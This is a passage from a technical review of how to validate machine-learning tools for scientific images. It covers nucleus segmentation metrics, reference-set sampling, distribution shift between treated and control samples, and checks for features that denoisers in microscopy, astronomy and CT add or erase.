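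Agreement between people and the tool cannot expose a mistake they share. *MicroscopyMatching* (2026) reports that its tool agreed with five annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. That makes the tool a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but the tool and all five annotators could be missing the same nuclei. In *Three-Blind Validation Strategy of Deep Learning Models for Image Segmentation*, an independent reviewer judges human and machine outlines without knowing which is which. This removes bias for or against the machine, but the reviewer still sees the same noisy image. A few dozen matched long exposures are a better check because the biologist can use them to estimate e and b directly.

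### How many objects to mark, and which ones

If a tool is right on a share p of n independent objects, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% accuracy on 100 objects, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 objects.

Nuclei in the same image share the same focus, staining and lighting, so they are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 nuclei include ten from each of ten images, and errors within an image have a correlation of 0.2. Dividing the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 gives the equivalent of 36 independent nuclei and a margin of about 10 points. It is therefore better to mark a small patch in each of many images than to mark a few images completely.

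The drug experiment needs more nuclei because it depends on a ratio. If the tool finds about 90% of nuclei in both groups, estimating r(t)/r(c) to within 5% takes roughly 340 independent nuclei per group. Even then, the interval stays inside the biologist's limits of 0.95 and 1.05 only if the estimate is almost exactly 1. A margin of 2.5% takes nearly 1,400 nuclei per group, so the biologist may decide to accept a wider tolerance or make a more modest claim.

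A random sample contains few of the difficult cases. If 5% of fields are crowded, 40 random fields will include about two. The biologist can instead draw 20 crowded and 20 ordinary fields at random and score the two groups separately. Suppose the tool is right 70% of the time in crowded fields and 95% in ordinary ones. The plain average, 82.5%, gives crowded fields too much weight. Weighting each score by how common that type of field is gives 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 95, or about 94%. Both groups should include every treatment, day and instrument. The reference set should also include some empty fields, to check whether the tool detects nuclei where there are none. Dim fields and rare cell types need groups of their own, but a small group gives only a rough estimate. A tool that finds all 20 dividing cells in a reference set could still be missing 14% of the dividing cells in the full data.

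It is safer to choose hard cases by brightness, crowding or experimental records than by keeping the images on which several tools fail, because many of those images may be mislabelled. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested selection by failure on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs whose labels people have since rechecked. About 11% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong, and only 11% of the images were clear, correctly labelled hard cases.

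Guo's result also suggests an efficient way to find bad labels, but correcting only the labels found this way would inflate the tool's score, because errors that the tool shares with the labels would remain. The biologist should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match the tool's output. When two annotators disagree, a third opinion is worth getting. *When Experts Disagree* (2025), a study of blood vessels in brain images, proposes using such uncertainty to decide where to annotate further.

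### What the scores can hide

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well two outlines A and B overlap:

IoU = area shared by A and B / area covered by A or B

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not touch. The same outlining error lowers IoU more for small objects. An outline one pixel too small all round gives an IoU of 0.81 for a nucleus 20 pixels across, but only 0.44 for one 6 pixels across. Errors can also be serious at an IoU of 0.9. If the tool draws treated nuclei 10% too small and untreated ones correctly, the drug appears to shrink nuclei. When people calculate IoU over a whole image, small objects have little effect on the score. In an image with ten nuclei of 1,000 pixels and ten of 50, a tool that misses all the small ones still scores 0.95.

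F1 counts objects. A detected nucleus is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a marked one exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Unmatched detections are false positives (FP) and unmatched marks are false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Laine and colleagues write that segmentation tools can reach IoU and F1 scores of 0.9 and above. However, a high F1 doesn't guarantee a correct comparison between samples. For example, if a drug has no effect, the treated and untreated dishes might each contain 100 nuclei. In the treated dish, the tool finds 90 of them and makes no false detections. In the untreated dish, it finds all 100 but also reports 11 that don't exist. F1 is about 0.95 for both dishes, but the counts are 90 and 111, so the drug appears to remove 19% of the cells.

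For restored images, the simplest score is pixel error, the typical difference in brightness between the restored picture and a clean one. Suppose a denoising tool erases a faint nucleus from an image 512 pixels square. If the nucleus covers 100 pixels and is 20 counts brighter than its surroundings, the root-mean-square error is √(100 × 20²/512²), or 0.4 counts. Making the whole picture one count too bright, which is usually harmless, gives a larger error, 1.0. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns as well as brightness, but its average over an image can also hide a small error. Laine and colleagues recommend maps that show where the restored picture differs from the clean one. They also compare the raw picture with the clean one, to check that the restored picture is a closer match.

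Researchers can calculate scores with the same name in different ways. Hirling, Tasnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis*, found at least five definitions each for "average precision" and "mean average precision". When they rescored the entries to three competitions, the rankings changed with the IoU threshold and with whether they averaged each image's scores or pooled the objects from all images first. They ask researchers to state both choices, and whether the score counts pixels or objects.

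For the drug experiment, the most useful comparison is between the tool's count and the reference count in each image, made separately for treated and untreated dishes. The biologist can later use the same pairs of counts to correct the final estimate.

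## Testing a ready-made tool on your own instrument and samples

A developer's published score is an average over the developer's own test images. Another laboratory may have the same kinds of images in different proportions, such as more dim or crowded fields. The tool is then no worse on any one kind, and the laboratory only has to recalculate the average using its own proportions. If the laboratory has a kind of image that the developer never tested, somebody has to measure how well the tool does on it. Both cases are called distribution shift.

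A new microscope can change pixel size, blur and detector gain at once. A new stain may mark a slightly different part of the cell. A lower exposure makes the images noisier. Moving to another site can change all of these, as well as who prepares the samples and, in medicine, the patients. The treatment under study can also change the images, which is easy to overlook. This change does the most damage because it affects only one side of the comparison.

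### Unequal error between conditions

Suppose the drug kills no cells but dims the stain, so that the tool finds 95% of the nuclei in control dishes and 80% in treated ones. If each dish has 1,000 nuclei, the tool counts 950 in the control and 800 in the treated dish, and the biologist wrongly reports a 16% fall in cell number.

A little dimming is enough to do this. Say control nuclei have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the tool finds every nucleus brighter than 67, which is 95% of them. If the drug makes each nucleus 19% dimmer, the tool finds only about 80%. Few people would notice that dimming on a screen, especially if the viewing software adjusts the contrast.

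The tool's average score here is 87.5%. A tool that finds 87.5% of the nuclei in both groups has the same average but gives the right ratio, so you can't tell the two tools apart by their averages. If the average over two equal groups is A, the worst case is a tool that finds every control nucleus and a share 2A − 1 of the treated ones. This produces a false fall of 2(1 − A), so even an average of 95% allows a false fall of 10%. The average alone would have to be at least 97.5% to ensure that a false effect stays within the biologist's 5% limit. The problem is even harder to see if the reference set is mostly controls. With nine control nuclei for every treated one, the average in the example rises to 93.5%.

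Collecting more data will not remove the false effect either. With 10,000 nuclei in each group, the tool counts 9,500 untreated nuclei and 8,000 treated ones. The
difference of 1,500 is about 11 times its random error, which is about √(9,500 + 8,000), or 132. Repeating the experiment would produce the same false effect, because the drug dims the stain every time.

Low contrast is a known weakness of these tools. *AI-Driven Segmentation and Analysis of Microbial Cells* (2025) found that SAM 2, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, was less sensitive in low-contrast microscope images than its predecessor. Tools can also outline objects that aren't there. According to Cellpose's release notes, the June 2026 version of its Cellpose-SAM model draws fewer spurious outlines in low-contrast regions than the earlier version did. In dim treated dishes, a tool may both miss real nuclei and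 add false ones, and the total can look right because these errors offset each other.

### Running the test

The biologist first fixes the software version and every setting, then runs the tool on the whole reference set. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, Archit and Pape (2026) tested SAM 3, a newer general model that takes a typed description of what to outline. On one collection of stained nuclei, it scored 0.37 out of 1 with the word "cell" and 0.51 with "bright spots", but found almost nothing with "nucleus". If the biologist uses part of the reference set to choose settings, they have to calculate the final score on the rest.

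The next step is to break the score down by instrument, batch, treatment and signal-to-noise ratio. For a nucleus, this ratio is its brightness above the background divided by the random scatter of the background. In the drug experiment the breakdown might look like this:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Share of control nuclei | Share of treated nuclei | Share the tool finds, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
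| High | 75% | 35% | 99% |
| Medium | 20% | 32% | 90% |
| Low | 5% | 33% | 50% |

The weighted average detection rates are 95% for controls and 80% for treated dishes, although the tool detects equally bright nuclei equally well in both. The rates differ because the treated dishes contain more dim nuclei, and a longer exposure would probably help. If the tool also missed more treated nuclei than control nuclei at high signal-to-noise ratio, the drug must have changed something else, perhaps their shape, and a longer exposure would not fix that.

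The third step is to add noise until the tool fails. Keeping each recorded photon with probability q and discarding the rest exactly reproduces the photon noise of an exposure q times as long. At q = 0.25, a pixel that averaged 100 photons averages 25, and its relative error doubles from 10% to 20%. Camera values are not photon counts, so the biologist has to subtract the camera's offset and divide by its gain before discarding photons, and add the detector's own noise afterwards. Running the tool at q = 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and so on gives a curve of the share of nuclei found against exposure. Treated and control dishes need separate curves. Running the tool on a few empty fields at each level shows when it starts finding nuclei in the noise.

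One version of this check needs no marks at all. The biologist photographs the same untreated field at full light and at 80% of it, within seconds. No cell has died in between, so any fall in the count comes from the tool. (This dims the background as well as the nuclei, so it only approximates a weaker stain.)

Finally, the biologist sets a rule for rejecting data, such as keeping only images with little enough noise for the tool to find at least 95% of the nuclei. If the tool does so in both groups, the ratio r(t)/r(c) lies between 0.95 and about 1.05 whatever the mix of images, provided false detections are rare. The biologist should fix the cut-off before looking at the drug's effect and apply it to whole images. Discarding individual dim nuclei would remove more treated cells than control cells and bring back the false effect. Rejecting whole images can also bias the comparison, though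 less, because the remaining treated images may be those in which the drug had the least effect. If the rule rejects far more treated images than controls, photographing the dishes again with more light is safer than analysing the remaining images.

### Losses at new sites and distances

*Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge* (Traut, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) describes an international contest to build programs that predict from brain scans whether a person has an autism diagnosis. The ten best programs reached an AUC of about 0.80 on a test set that the organisers had kept private, but 0.72 on an outside sample added after the challenge ended. Given one person with a diagnosis and one without, they ranked the pair wrongly about 20 times in 100 on the private test set and 28 times in 100 on the outside sample. The programs lost about a quarter of their advantage over guessing,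 even though the contestants had never been able to tune them on the private test set.

An average over sites can hide worse results at individual sites. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) used scans of 871 people from 17 sites. They trained on 16 sites, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every site. A graph neural network had a mean AUC of 0.653, but at two sites it did worse than guessing. Some of that may be chance, because with about 50 people per site, an AUC of 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15. A laboratory that breaks its own score down into small groups will have the same problem. Performance held up on an external cohort, which suggests that leaving out whole sites gives a fairly realistic estimate of performance on new data.

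Seismologists have measured much larger losses. They use programs called phase pickers to mark when an earthquake's waves reach a station. PhaseNet, one of the most widely used, was trained on earthquakes in northern California. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS*, ran it on American recordings of distant earthquakes, whose waves arrive with lower frequencies. They counted an arrival time as correct if it was within 0.1 seconds of the analyst's.

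| Version of PhaseNet | Share of analysts' picks found | Share of its own picks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on northern California | 4.1% | 60% |
| Trained on distant earthquakes | 34.5% | 40% |
| Same data, about 120 times larger | 42.5% | 47% |

The Californian version looks best if you check only the picks it made, because it fails by missing arrivals. Missed nuclei are similarly easy to overlook in an image that outlines only the detected ones. Counting the picks would have been an easy way to notice the problem, since by these figures the Californian version made about a twelfth as many as the retrained version.

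The exact size of the gap calls for some caution, because a tolerance of 0.1 seconds is strict for slow, distant waves. PhaseNet also takes three channels of ground motion as input, but Ma and colleagues had only one per recording, so they filled the other two with zeros. The Californian version, unlike the retrained one, had not been trained on such inputs, so part of the loss may come from the input format. Users of microscopy tools can cause the same kind of shift by giving a single-colour image to a model built for several colours.

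Training on more varied data helps with some shifts but not others. In *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection*, Abdel Rehem and Arora trained four types of network on recordings spread evenly over all distances, and the networks detected near and distant earthquakes about equally well. But all four did significantly worse on earthquakes from Japan, which the researchers had left out of the training data. On these, the networks also did worse than STA/LTA, a classical method that raises an alarm when the average signal over a short window is large compared with the average over a long one. STA/LTA performed consistently in every region. This is a reason to run the simple baseline again on each new instrument or site, even if the network beat it at the old one.

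### How far general models have solved the problem

The newest cell-finding models train on far more varied images than earlier ones. Most build on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned to outline objects from 11 million mostly everyday images. Cellpose-SAM added 22,826 microscope images to the training, with 3.34 million marked cells and nuclei. *Segment Anything for Microscopy* (Archit, Freckmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced µSAM, which added about 17,000 images for light microscopy.

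Archit and Pape compared such models on 36 collections of images. At each of ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, they divided the number of objects whose outlines overlapped the marked ones well enough by the total number of correct, false and missed objects. The score is the average of these ten results. This is a strict measure. A tool that counts the nuclei perfectly but outlines each with an overlap of 0.72 passes five of the ten thresholds and scores only 0.5. The µSAM column gives results with a new outlining method that Archit and Pape introduce in the same paper.

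| Images | Cellpose 3 | Cellpose-SAM | µSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstained cells, average of nine collections | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Fluorescent nuclei, average of nine collections | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Microbes (TOIAM) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Myeloma plasma cells (SegPC) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Plant roots (PlantSeg) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Nuclei (Arvidsson) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Nuclei (DynamicNuclearNet) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

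Cellpose-SAM, a newer and broader model than Cellpose 3, had a higher average score in all four types of image that Archit and Pape tested. But its scores ranged from 0.90 on microbes to 0.16 on plant roots, and it did worse than Cellpose 3 on four of the nine collections of nuclei. A biologist who upgraded because of the higher average could have got worse outlines. *CellSAM*, whose developers report human-level results, scored 0.85 on a yeast collection and 0.10 on LIVECell, a large collection of unstained cells.

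These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the models handle unfamiliar data, because some of the models had trained on other images from the same collections. Archit and Pape also helped to develop µSAM. Other groups have tested models on data more clearly separate from the training images. The *SAMCell* developers tried their model, which is also built on SAM, on cell types and microscopes absent from its training data and report that it beat Cellpose and StarDist. *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data* (Miao, Surguladze and colleagues, 2026) used the team's own cell-culture images. Cellpose-SAM did well on unstained cells, and the SAM-based models did consistently well on fluorescent ones. On tissue images with many stains, no model was consistently best, and the choice of model changed which cell types the later analysis identified.

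Earthquake models can also work on laboratory recordings of the tiny elastic waves that rock emits when it cracks. Yu, Cai and Liu (2026), in *Convergent representations of elastic-wave structure emerge across deliberately distinct seismic training routes*, tested four earthquake models, including PhaseNet, on such recordings and adjusted only the detection thresholds. All four detected the waves better than untrained copies of the same models. At first the arrival was always in the middle of the recording, so a program that always picked the middle would have scored perfectly. Yu and colleagues therefore varied the arrival's position, and all four models had a smaller typical error than a constant guess. This is good evidence that the models transfer to short recordings, though the team did not test continuous data.

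Improving a model on one task can also make it worse at another. In *Are Seismic Foundation Models More Than Glorified Feature Extractors?*, Laurenti, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training of their best earthquake classifier. It gained 6.9 percentage points of precision in picking arrivals but lost 9.6 points of accuracy in classification. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model to improve results on dim images of treated samples should therefore recheck its performance on every group of images, including the controls.

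### Automatic warnings and their limits

In 2021, Laine and colleagues called for ways to judge a prediction without ground truth. Several kinds of warning now exist for images on which the software may fail, but none can replace the reference set.

The simplest warning sign is low confidence from the model itself. µSAM, for example, estimates the quality of each outline it draws. But such scores cover only the objects a model finds, so they can't reveal a missed nucleus. Confidence can also rise on unfamiliar data. A classifier typically turns an internal score z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z grows in proportion to brightness, an image ten times too bright raises z from 2 to 20 and the confidence from 88% to above 99.99%. Many tools rescale brightness first, which prevents this particular failure.

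You can also compare several models, since disagreement between them often means the image is difficult. Agreement is less informative when the models are related. Cellpose-SAM, µSAM and CellSAM, for example, are all built on SAM and may share its weaknesses.

A third kind of warning measures how far a new image lies from the images on which the user has already tested the tool. A basic version takes a few features, such as background level, noise, sharpness and typical nucleus size, and calculates

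D² = Σ ((x(j) − m(j)) / s(j))²

where x(j) is the value of feature j in the new image, and m(j) and s(j) are its mean and standard deviation in the reference set. A large D will catch a wrong pixel size or a tenfold change in gain. The user has to choose the alarm level, and if 5% of ordinary images exceed it, a study of 2,000 images will produce 100 false alarms. A large D also doesn't prove that the output is wrong. Cracking rock is a long way from an earthquake, yet the pickers coped with it.

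This alarm would miss the dimmed stain. If brightness normally varies between images with a standard deviation of 20%, a 19% drop is about one standard deviation, and almost no single treated image would look unusual. Comparing the average brightness of the two groups is much more sensitive. With 50 images in each group, the standard error of the difference is 20% × √(2/50), or 4%, so a 19% drop is nearly five times the standard error. The biologist can make this comparison in a few minutes without marking any nuclei. The comparison will underestimate the dimming if it uses only the nuclei that the tool found, because the tool misses the dimmest ones.

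## Removing noise without adding features that were never there

The biologist could find more of the dim nuclei by exposing the treated dishes for longer, but the extra light would harm the living cells. Restoration software can instead turn a dim, grainy image into a clean one, either by removing noise alone (denoising) or by also sharpening a blurred or coarsely sampled image. However, the restored image contains information that did not come from the measurement, and this can include false features.

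### Where the missing information comes from

Suppose a pixel reads 12 and noise typically shifts readings by 2 in either direction. The true value could easily be 10 or 14. For a whole image, an enormous number of clean versions fit the measurement, and the one the network returns depends on what it learned from its training data.

One case is simple enough to solve exactly. Say the true signals in the training data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and variance s², and each measurement y adds independent Gaussian noise with variance v. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

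estimate = m + s²/(s² + v) × (y − m)

The fraction is the weight given to the data. With s² = 1 and v = 4, the data have a weight of 0.2 and the training mean has a weight of 0.8. A rare feature 5 units above the training mean therefore shrinks, on average, to 1 unit above it.

The formula is correct, and for signals like those in the training data it cuts the mean squared error from 4 to 0.8. It is more accurate on average than the raw reading for any signal within about 2.4 units of the mean, which covers more than 98% of the training signals. But for the rare feature its typical error is 4, twice that of the raw reading. The denoised values of the feature also look misleadingly precise, because they scatter with a standard deviation of only 0.4 over repeated readings, compared with 2 for the raw values.

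The same formula can add a feature. Suppose the training signals average 5 at some position because a nucleus is usually there, but the new sample has none. The raw reading is then 0 on average, and the estimate is 5 + 0.2 × (0 − 5) = 4. More light reduces both errors. Averaging 16 exposures lowers v to 0.25 and raises the weight of the data to 0.8, so the estimate is 4 for the rare feature and 1 where the nucleus is absent.

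Real networks learn much more complicated patterns than a mean and a variance, but one trained to minimise squared error still approximates an average over all the clean images that fit the data, weighted by how probable the training data make them. If 30% of that weight belongs to images with a spot of brightness 10, and the rest to images without it, the output has a faint spot of brightness 3. A generative network is trained to produce realistic images, so it may instead return one of the plausible images, with the spot either at full brightness or absent. That image looks sharper, but if the network picks in proportion to probability, the mean squared error at the spot doubles, from 21 to 42.

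### Training with and without clean images

Supervised denoisers learn from pairs of noisy and clean images of the same thing, with the clean ones coming from long exposures or simulations. Self-supervised denoisers need no clean images. Noise2Noise, for example, trains a network to predict a second noisy image of an unchanged sample from the first. Since the first image holds no information about the noise in the second, the best prediction is the signal itself. Noise2Void needs only single noisy images. It hides a pixel and trains the network to predict it from the surrounding pixels, which works if neighbouring pixels share signal but not noise.

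Correlated noise violates that assumption. Suppose the background is flat and the noise in two adjacent pixels has a correlation ρ. The best prediction of the hidden pixel's noise is then ρ times its neighbour's noise, so a share ρ² of the noise variance survives the denoising. Radio telescopes are an extreme case, because the telescope's beam spreads both the signal and the noise over several pixels. For a beam 3.75 pixels wide, ρ is about 0.9, so even one neighbour preserves about 80% of the noise variance. The remaining noise appears as smooth blobs about as wide as the beam, which look like small, distant galaxies.

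In microscopy, noise can be correlated between pixels because of camera stripes, or because software smooths, resizes or compresses images before saving them. Biologists should therefore denoise the original files before any other processing. It also helps to photograph an empty field first and calculate the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If that correlation is clearly above zero, a method that assumes independent noise is the wrong choice.

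### False galaxies

A supervised denoiser can be trained on correlated noise and still add false features. The best count of these features comes from *Deep and Sparse Denoising Benchmarks for Spectral Data Cubes of High-z Galaxies* (2026), in which Lahiry, Díaz-Santos and colleagues tested denoisers for ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile. ALMA records a galaxy as a cube, a stack of images that each show gas moving at a different speed towards or away from Earth. The team simulated 20,000 cubes of 36 images. Each cube contained a rotating central galaxy, one to four fainter companions and noise blurred by the telescope beam. They trained a U-Net, a common type of neural network for images, on 16,000 cubes and kept 2,000 for testing. They compared it with a wavelet method, which needs no training and works by splitting a cube into patterns of different sizes and discarding those too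 weak to stand out from the noise.

The U-Net reduced pixel error to about a fifth of its original size, while the wavelet method reduced it to between 50% and 60%. But 85.2% of the U-Net's cubes had false structure in at least one of the 36 images, compared with 35.5% for the wavelet method. In the published examples, the U-Net's false structures look like companion galaxies, which is consistent with its training data, where every central galaxy had at least one companion.

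Lahiry and colleagues counted an image if more than 10% of the light in its detected structures lay outside the true outlines, so the 85.2% is not a rate of false galaxies. In an image with almost no real emission, a single faint blob is enough to pass that threshold, and a real galaxy drawn slightly too large could also count. If all 36 images were independent and equally likely to be counted, a rate of about 5% per image would produce 85% per cube. About 96% of the U-Net's false structures were in the images at the extreme speeds, where there is little real light. An astronomer could reasonably trust the bright central galaxy in such a cube but should doubt a faint companion at the edge of the speed range.

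The wavelet method made the opposite error. For the faintest extended galaxies, it recovered only 30% to 40% of the light within the measuring circle, while the U-Net recovered nearly all of it. (For compact galaxies in heavy noise, the U-Net reported about 10% too much.)

The network also erased real structure. Lahiry and colleagues ran both methods on ALMA data from W2246–0526, a very luminous galaxy that is merging with its neighbours and has diffuse gas around it. The U-Net kept about 80% of the light in the central circle and lost the diffuse emission outside it. The wavelet method kept about 96% of the central light and preserved the diffuse emission. As in the shrinkage example, the network removed a rare feature along with the noise, in this case because none of the training cubes contained such gas.

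### False atoms

Electron microscopists need denoising for much the same reason as the biologist, since the beam that forms the image also damages the specimen. Earlier denoisers had drawn columns of atoms that were not there. Channing, Keller and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy*. They retrained Noise2Atom, a denoiser published in 2020 for images of tiny catalyst clusters, on their own images of more than 30 materials, and ran it on 100 images kept out of training. Where the input showed clear rows of atoms, the output was a clean lattice. Elsewhere, it added a regular pattern to areas where the microscope had not resolved any atoms, or flattened most of the picture to a single shade.

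The false pattern showed up as extra power in the middle range of spatial frequencies, which covers detail of intermediate size. Noise2Atom's output had about 23% more power there than the raw images. Removing noise should lower the power at every frequency, so a rise is a warning sign, and checking for one doesn't require a clean image. However, Channing and colleagues were promoting their own denoiser and show only four of Noise2Atom's outputs, so their results establish that the failure happens but not how often.

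Channing and colleagues also retrained a version of Noise2Void, which smoothed background speckle into blobs and kept only 36% of edge strength. In a blind comparison, five microscopists preferred the group's new denoiser to Noise2Void in 70.2% of 486 judgements. Without clean images to check against, this shows only which pictures experts like, and they would probably like a realistic false feature too. The new denoiser works by imitating a longer exposure and a stronger beam, and in one test the group compared its imitation of longer exposures with real ones of gold particles. The imitation was smoother, as it should be, but it also brightened the background, which the real exposures did not.

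### Checks that need no clean image

Subtracting the denoised image from the raw one shows what the software removed. If it removed only noise, the difference should match the expected noise level and show no visible outlines. The rare feature in the shrinkage example leaves 4 of its 5 units in the difference, which in a single pixel is only twice the noise. If the feature covers 25 pixels, the error of their average falls to 0.4, and the erased feature stands out at ten times that error. A false feature leaves a dip in the difference, which can be detected in the same way. The check misses features that are both small and faint. For example, a false spot 1 unit high that covers nine pixels leaves a dip of 1 with an error of 0.67, which is too small to notice. Correlated noise makes the check harder because it leaves blobs in the difference even when the denoiser has worked perfectly.

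Another check is to feed in pure noise, so that any structure in the output must be false. *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network* (Shang and Fuchs, 2026) applies this check to a denoiser for measurements on nitrogen-vacancy centres, single defects in diamond that work as magnetic sensors. A laser makes the defect glow, and the brightness traces a curve whose oscillations reveal nearby carbon nuclei, so an oscillation added by the denoiser could be mistaken for a nucleus. The paper shows ten outputs for computer-generated noise, all nearly flat and with no false peaks in their frequency spectra.

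That is reassuring, but ten clean outputs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a denoiser that produces a false signal up to 26% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean outputs, which is easy to test when a computer generates the noise. Computer-generated noise may lack the stripes and correlations of a real detector, however, so the biologist should also use real images of empty fields. Even these may not reveal false features that appear only alongside real ones. For example, a network that has learned that galaxies have companions might add one beside a galaxy but not to an empty sky. To test whether the denoiser erases real features, the biologist adds artificial nuclei of known brightness to the empty fields and measures how much of each one remains after denoising.

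A denoiser can also return flat output from pure noise and still be inaccurate on real signals. Shang and Fuchs measured accuracy on real signals separately, using three defects. They averaged at most ten sweeps (repeats of the measurement), denoised the result and compared it with a curve fitted to the average of 200 sweeps. They tested two versions of the denoiser. One was trained only on simulations. The other, which they had used for the pure-noise test, had small added layers that they fine-tuned on real data. The table gives the median error in percentage points of brightness.

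| Defect | No denoising | Trained on simulations only | Fine-tuned on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.02 | 1.86 |

For two of the three defects, the version trained on simulations was worse than no denoising. Shang and Fuchs had matched the simulated noise to their experiment, and they attribute the failure to drift and correlated fluctuations that the simulation left out. Averaging more sweeps hardly changed this version's error. In the shrinkage formula, the data get more weight as the noise falls, so an output that stays the same when the input improves depends too much on the training data. A microscopist can check for this by denoising a short and a longer exposure of the same preserved sample.

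Users can also check a sharpened image by blurring and coarsening it as the instrument would have done, then comparing the result with the original input. HallAssess is one such method. A mismatch larger than the noise proves that the restored image is wrong, but a match shows only that it is consistent with the input. For example, if a detector reports only the sum of two neighbouring pixels and their true values are 3 and 7, it reports 10. A restored pair of 7 and 3, or of 10 and 0, would also pass the check. Software that makes an image four times finer in each direction replaces every pixel with 16, so this check cannot test most of the new detail. Plain denoising has no blur to repeat, so the check is the same as inspecting what the software removed.

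### Checks against a clean image

Detail that the instrument did not record can only be checked against a better measurement, which for the biologist means the matched long exposures from the reference set. Comparing the output with these can reveal both added and erased structure, but only in the fields that the biologist photographed twice. A single score for the whole image can also hide a missing nucleus, as the pixel-error example in the section on reference sets showed.

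Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration have developed a way to compare two images piece by piece. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, divide the restored image and the reference into small patches, for example 64 pixels square. A Fourier transform splits each patch into patterns from coarse to fine. For each level of fineness q, they calculate the Fourier ring correlation,

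FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier components of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all components at that level. The value is near 1 where the patches agree. It normally falls towards the finest detail, which is mostly noise. If it drops below a set level too early, while the detail is still fairly coarse, the method flags the patch. Experts determine what counts as too early by marking false features in a few example images.

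Kc and colleagues tried this on two networks that restored CT scans after a fourfold reduction in resolution. One had turned a single loop of bowel into two. The test used 12,032 patches from one patient, who had also supplied the example images for setting the threshold, so the method may work less well on other people. The method flagged 3.7% of the first network's patches when the scans were of the kind the network had trained on, and 6.5% when they came from a sharper type of reconstruction. The second network scored better than the first on both standard measures of image quality, yet the method flagged 7.5% of its patches in the sharper scans. Kc and colleagues note that some of that increase could be false alarms.

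The method can flag a patch that contains no invented feature, because blurring also reduces agreement with the reference. In the sharper scans, it flagged 39% of the patches produced by ordinary interpolation, which mainly blurs. A person still has to look at each flagged patch and decide whether the software added something, erased something or only blurred the image. In one CT slice, the method also passed several patches with visible false features, although it caught the same features in neighbouring slices. Kc and colleagues did not test it on denoising, and they warn that stray noise may interfere with it there.

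*CHEM* aims to measure how prone a model is to such errors. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, break images into wavelet patterns and use a set of images with known answers to work out a margin for each pattern. The margin is wide enough to contain the true strength of the pattern in, say, 99% of cases. (This is a form of conformal prediction, which a later section explains.) Only the part of an error beyond the margin counts:

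score = max(|restored − true| − margin, 0)

If the restored strength is 8, the true strength 3 and the margin 2, the score is 3. The method caps each score and averages the capped scores over all patterns and test images.

On 2,232 blurred galaxy images, a U-Net trained on squared error produced conspicuous false textures, which CHEM located. Two other designs did not produce them, though one had about 360 times fewer adjustable numbers than the U-Net and the other about 13 times more, so a network's size is a poor guide to its safety. Li and colleagues also found that models of similar accuracy can differ in how much they hallucinate, so it is worth calculating a hallucination score before choosing between them. But every score requires the true image, so CHEM cannot be used to check whether a particular nucleus in a biologist's new picture is real. Its margins also hold only if the new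 images resemble those used to set them. If the margins came from untreated cells, they may be too narrow for treated ones.

### When to measure and when only to look

The biologist can use denoised images to find cells, choose fields, follow a cell from one frame to the next or draw outlines, but it is safer to measure brightness in the raw pixels inside those outlines. Suppose the nuclei in the training data had an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 40. The data again get a weight of 0.2. If the drug dims the stain by 19%, the denoised nuclei average about 96, so a real fall of 19% appears as one of 4%. The average of 400 raw readings has an error of about 2, so it would show the fall clearly without denoising.

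Counting nuclei in denoised images is acceptable if the biologist has tested the whole procedure, denoising and counting together, on treated and untreated dishes separately. The ratio r(t)/r(c) then includes any nuclei that the denoiser adds or erases. Without that test, the counts are not safe to publish. A rare structure that shows up only after denoising is not safe to publish either, until a better measurement confirms it. Repeating the dim exposure is weak confirmation, because an error from the training data can return every time, like the absent nucleus that came out at 4. Retraining the network is not enough either. When Lahiry and colleagues trained their U-Net three times on the same data, some false features vanished but others appeared in the same place in all three outputs.

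Denoising is most justified where more light would ruin the experiment. Halving the noise on ordinary structures is equivalent to collecting four times as much light. For diamond measurements, Shang and Fuchs advertise a speedup of up to 40 times, which matches the step from 200 sweeps to 5, but the gain in accuracy is smaller. If errors fall with the square root of the number of sweeps, using the fine-tuned denoiser was equivalent to taking about five times as many sweeps for the first defect, twice as many for the second and almost no more for the third. With many sweeps, its advantage could even reverse slightly. So a denoiser is useful mainly for dim data, and how much it helps can differ between samples measured in the same laboratory.

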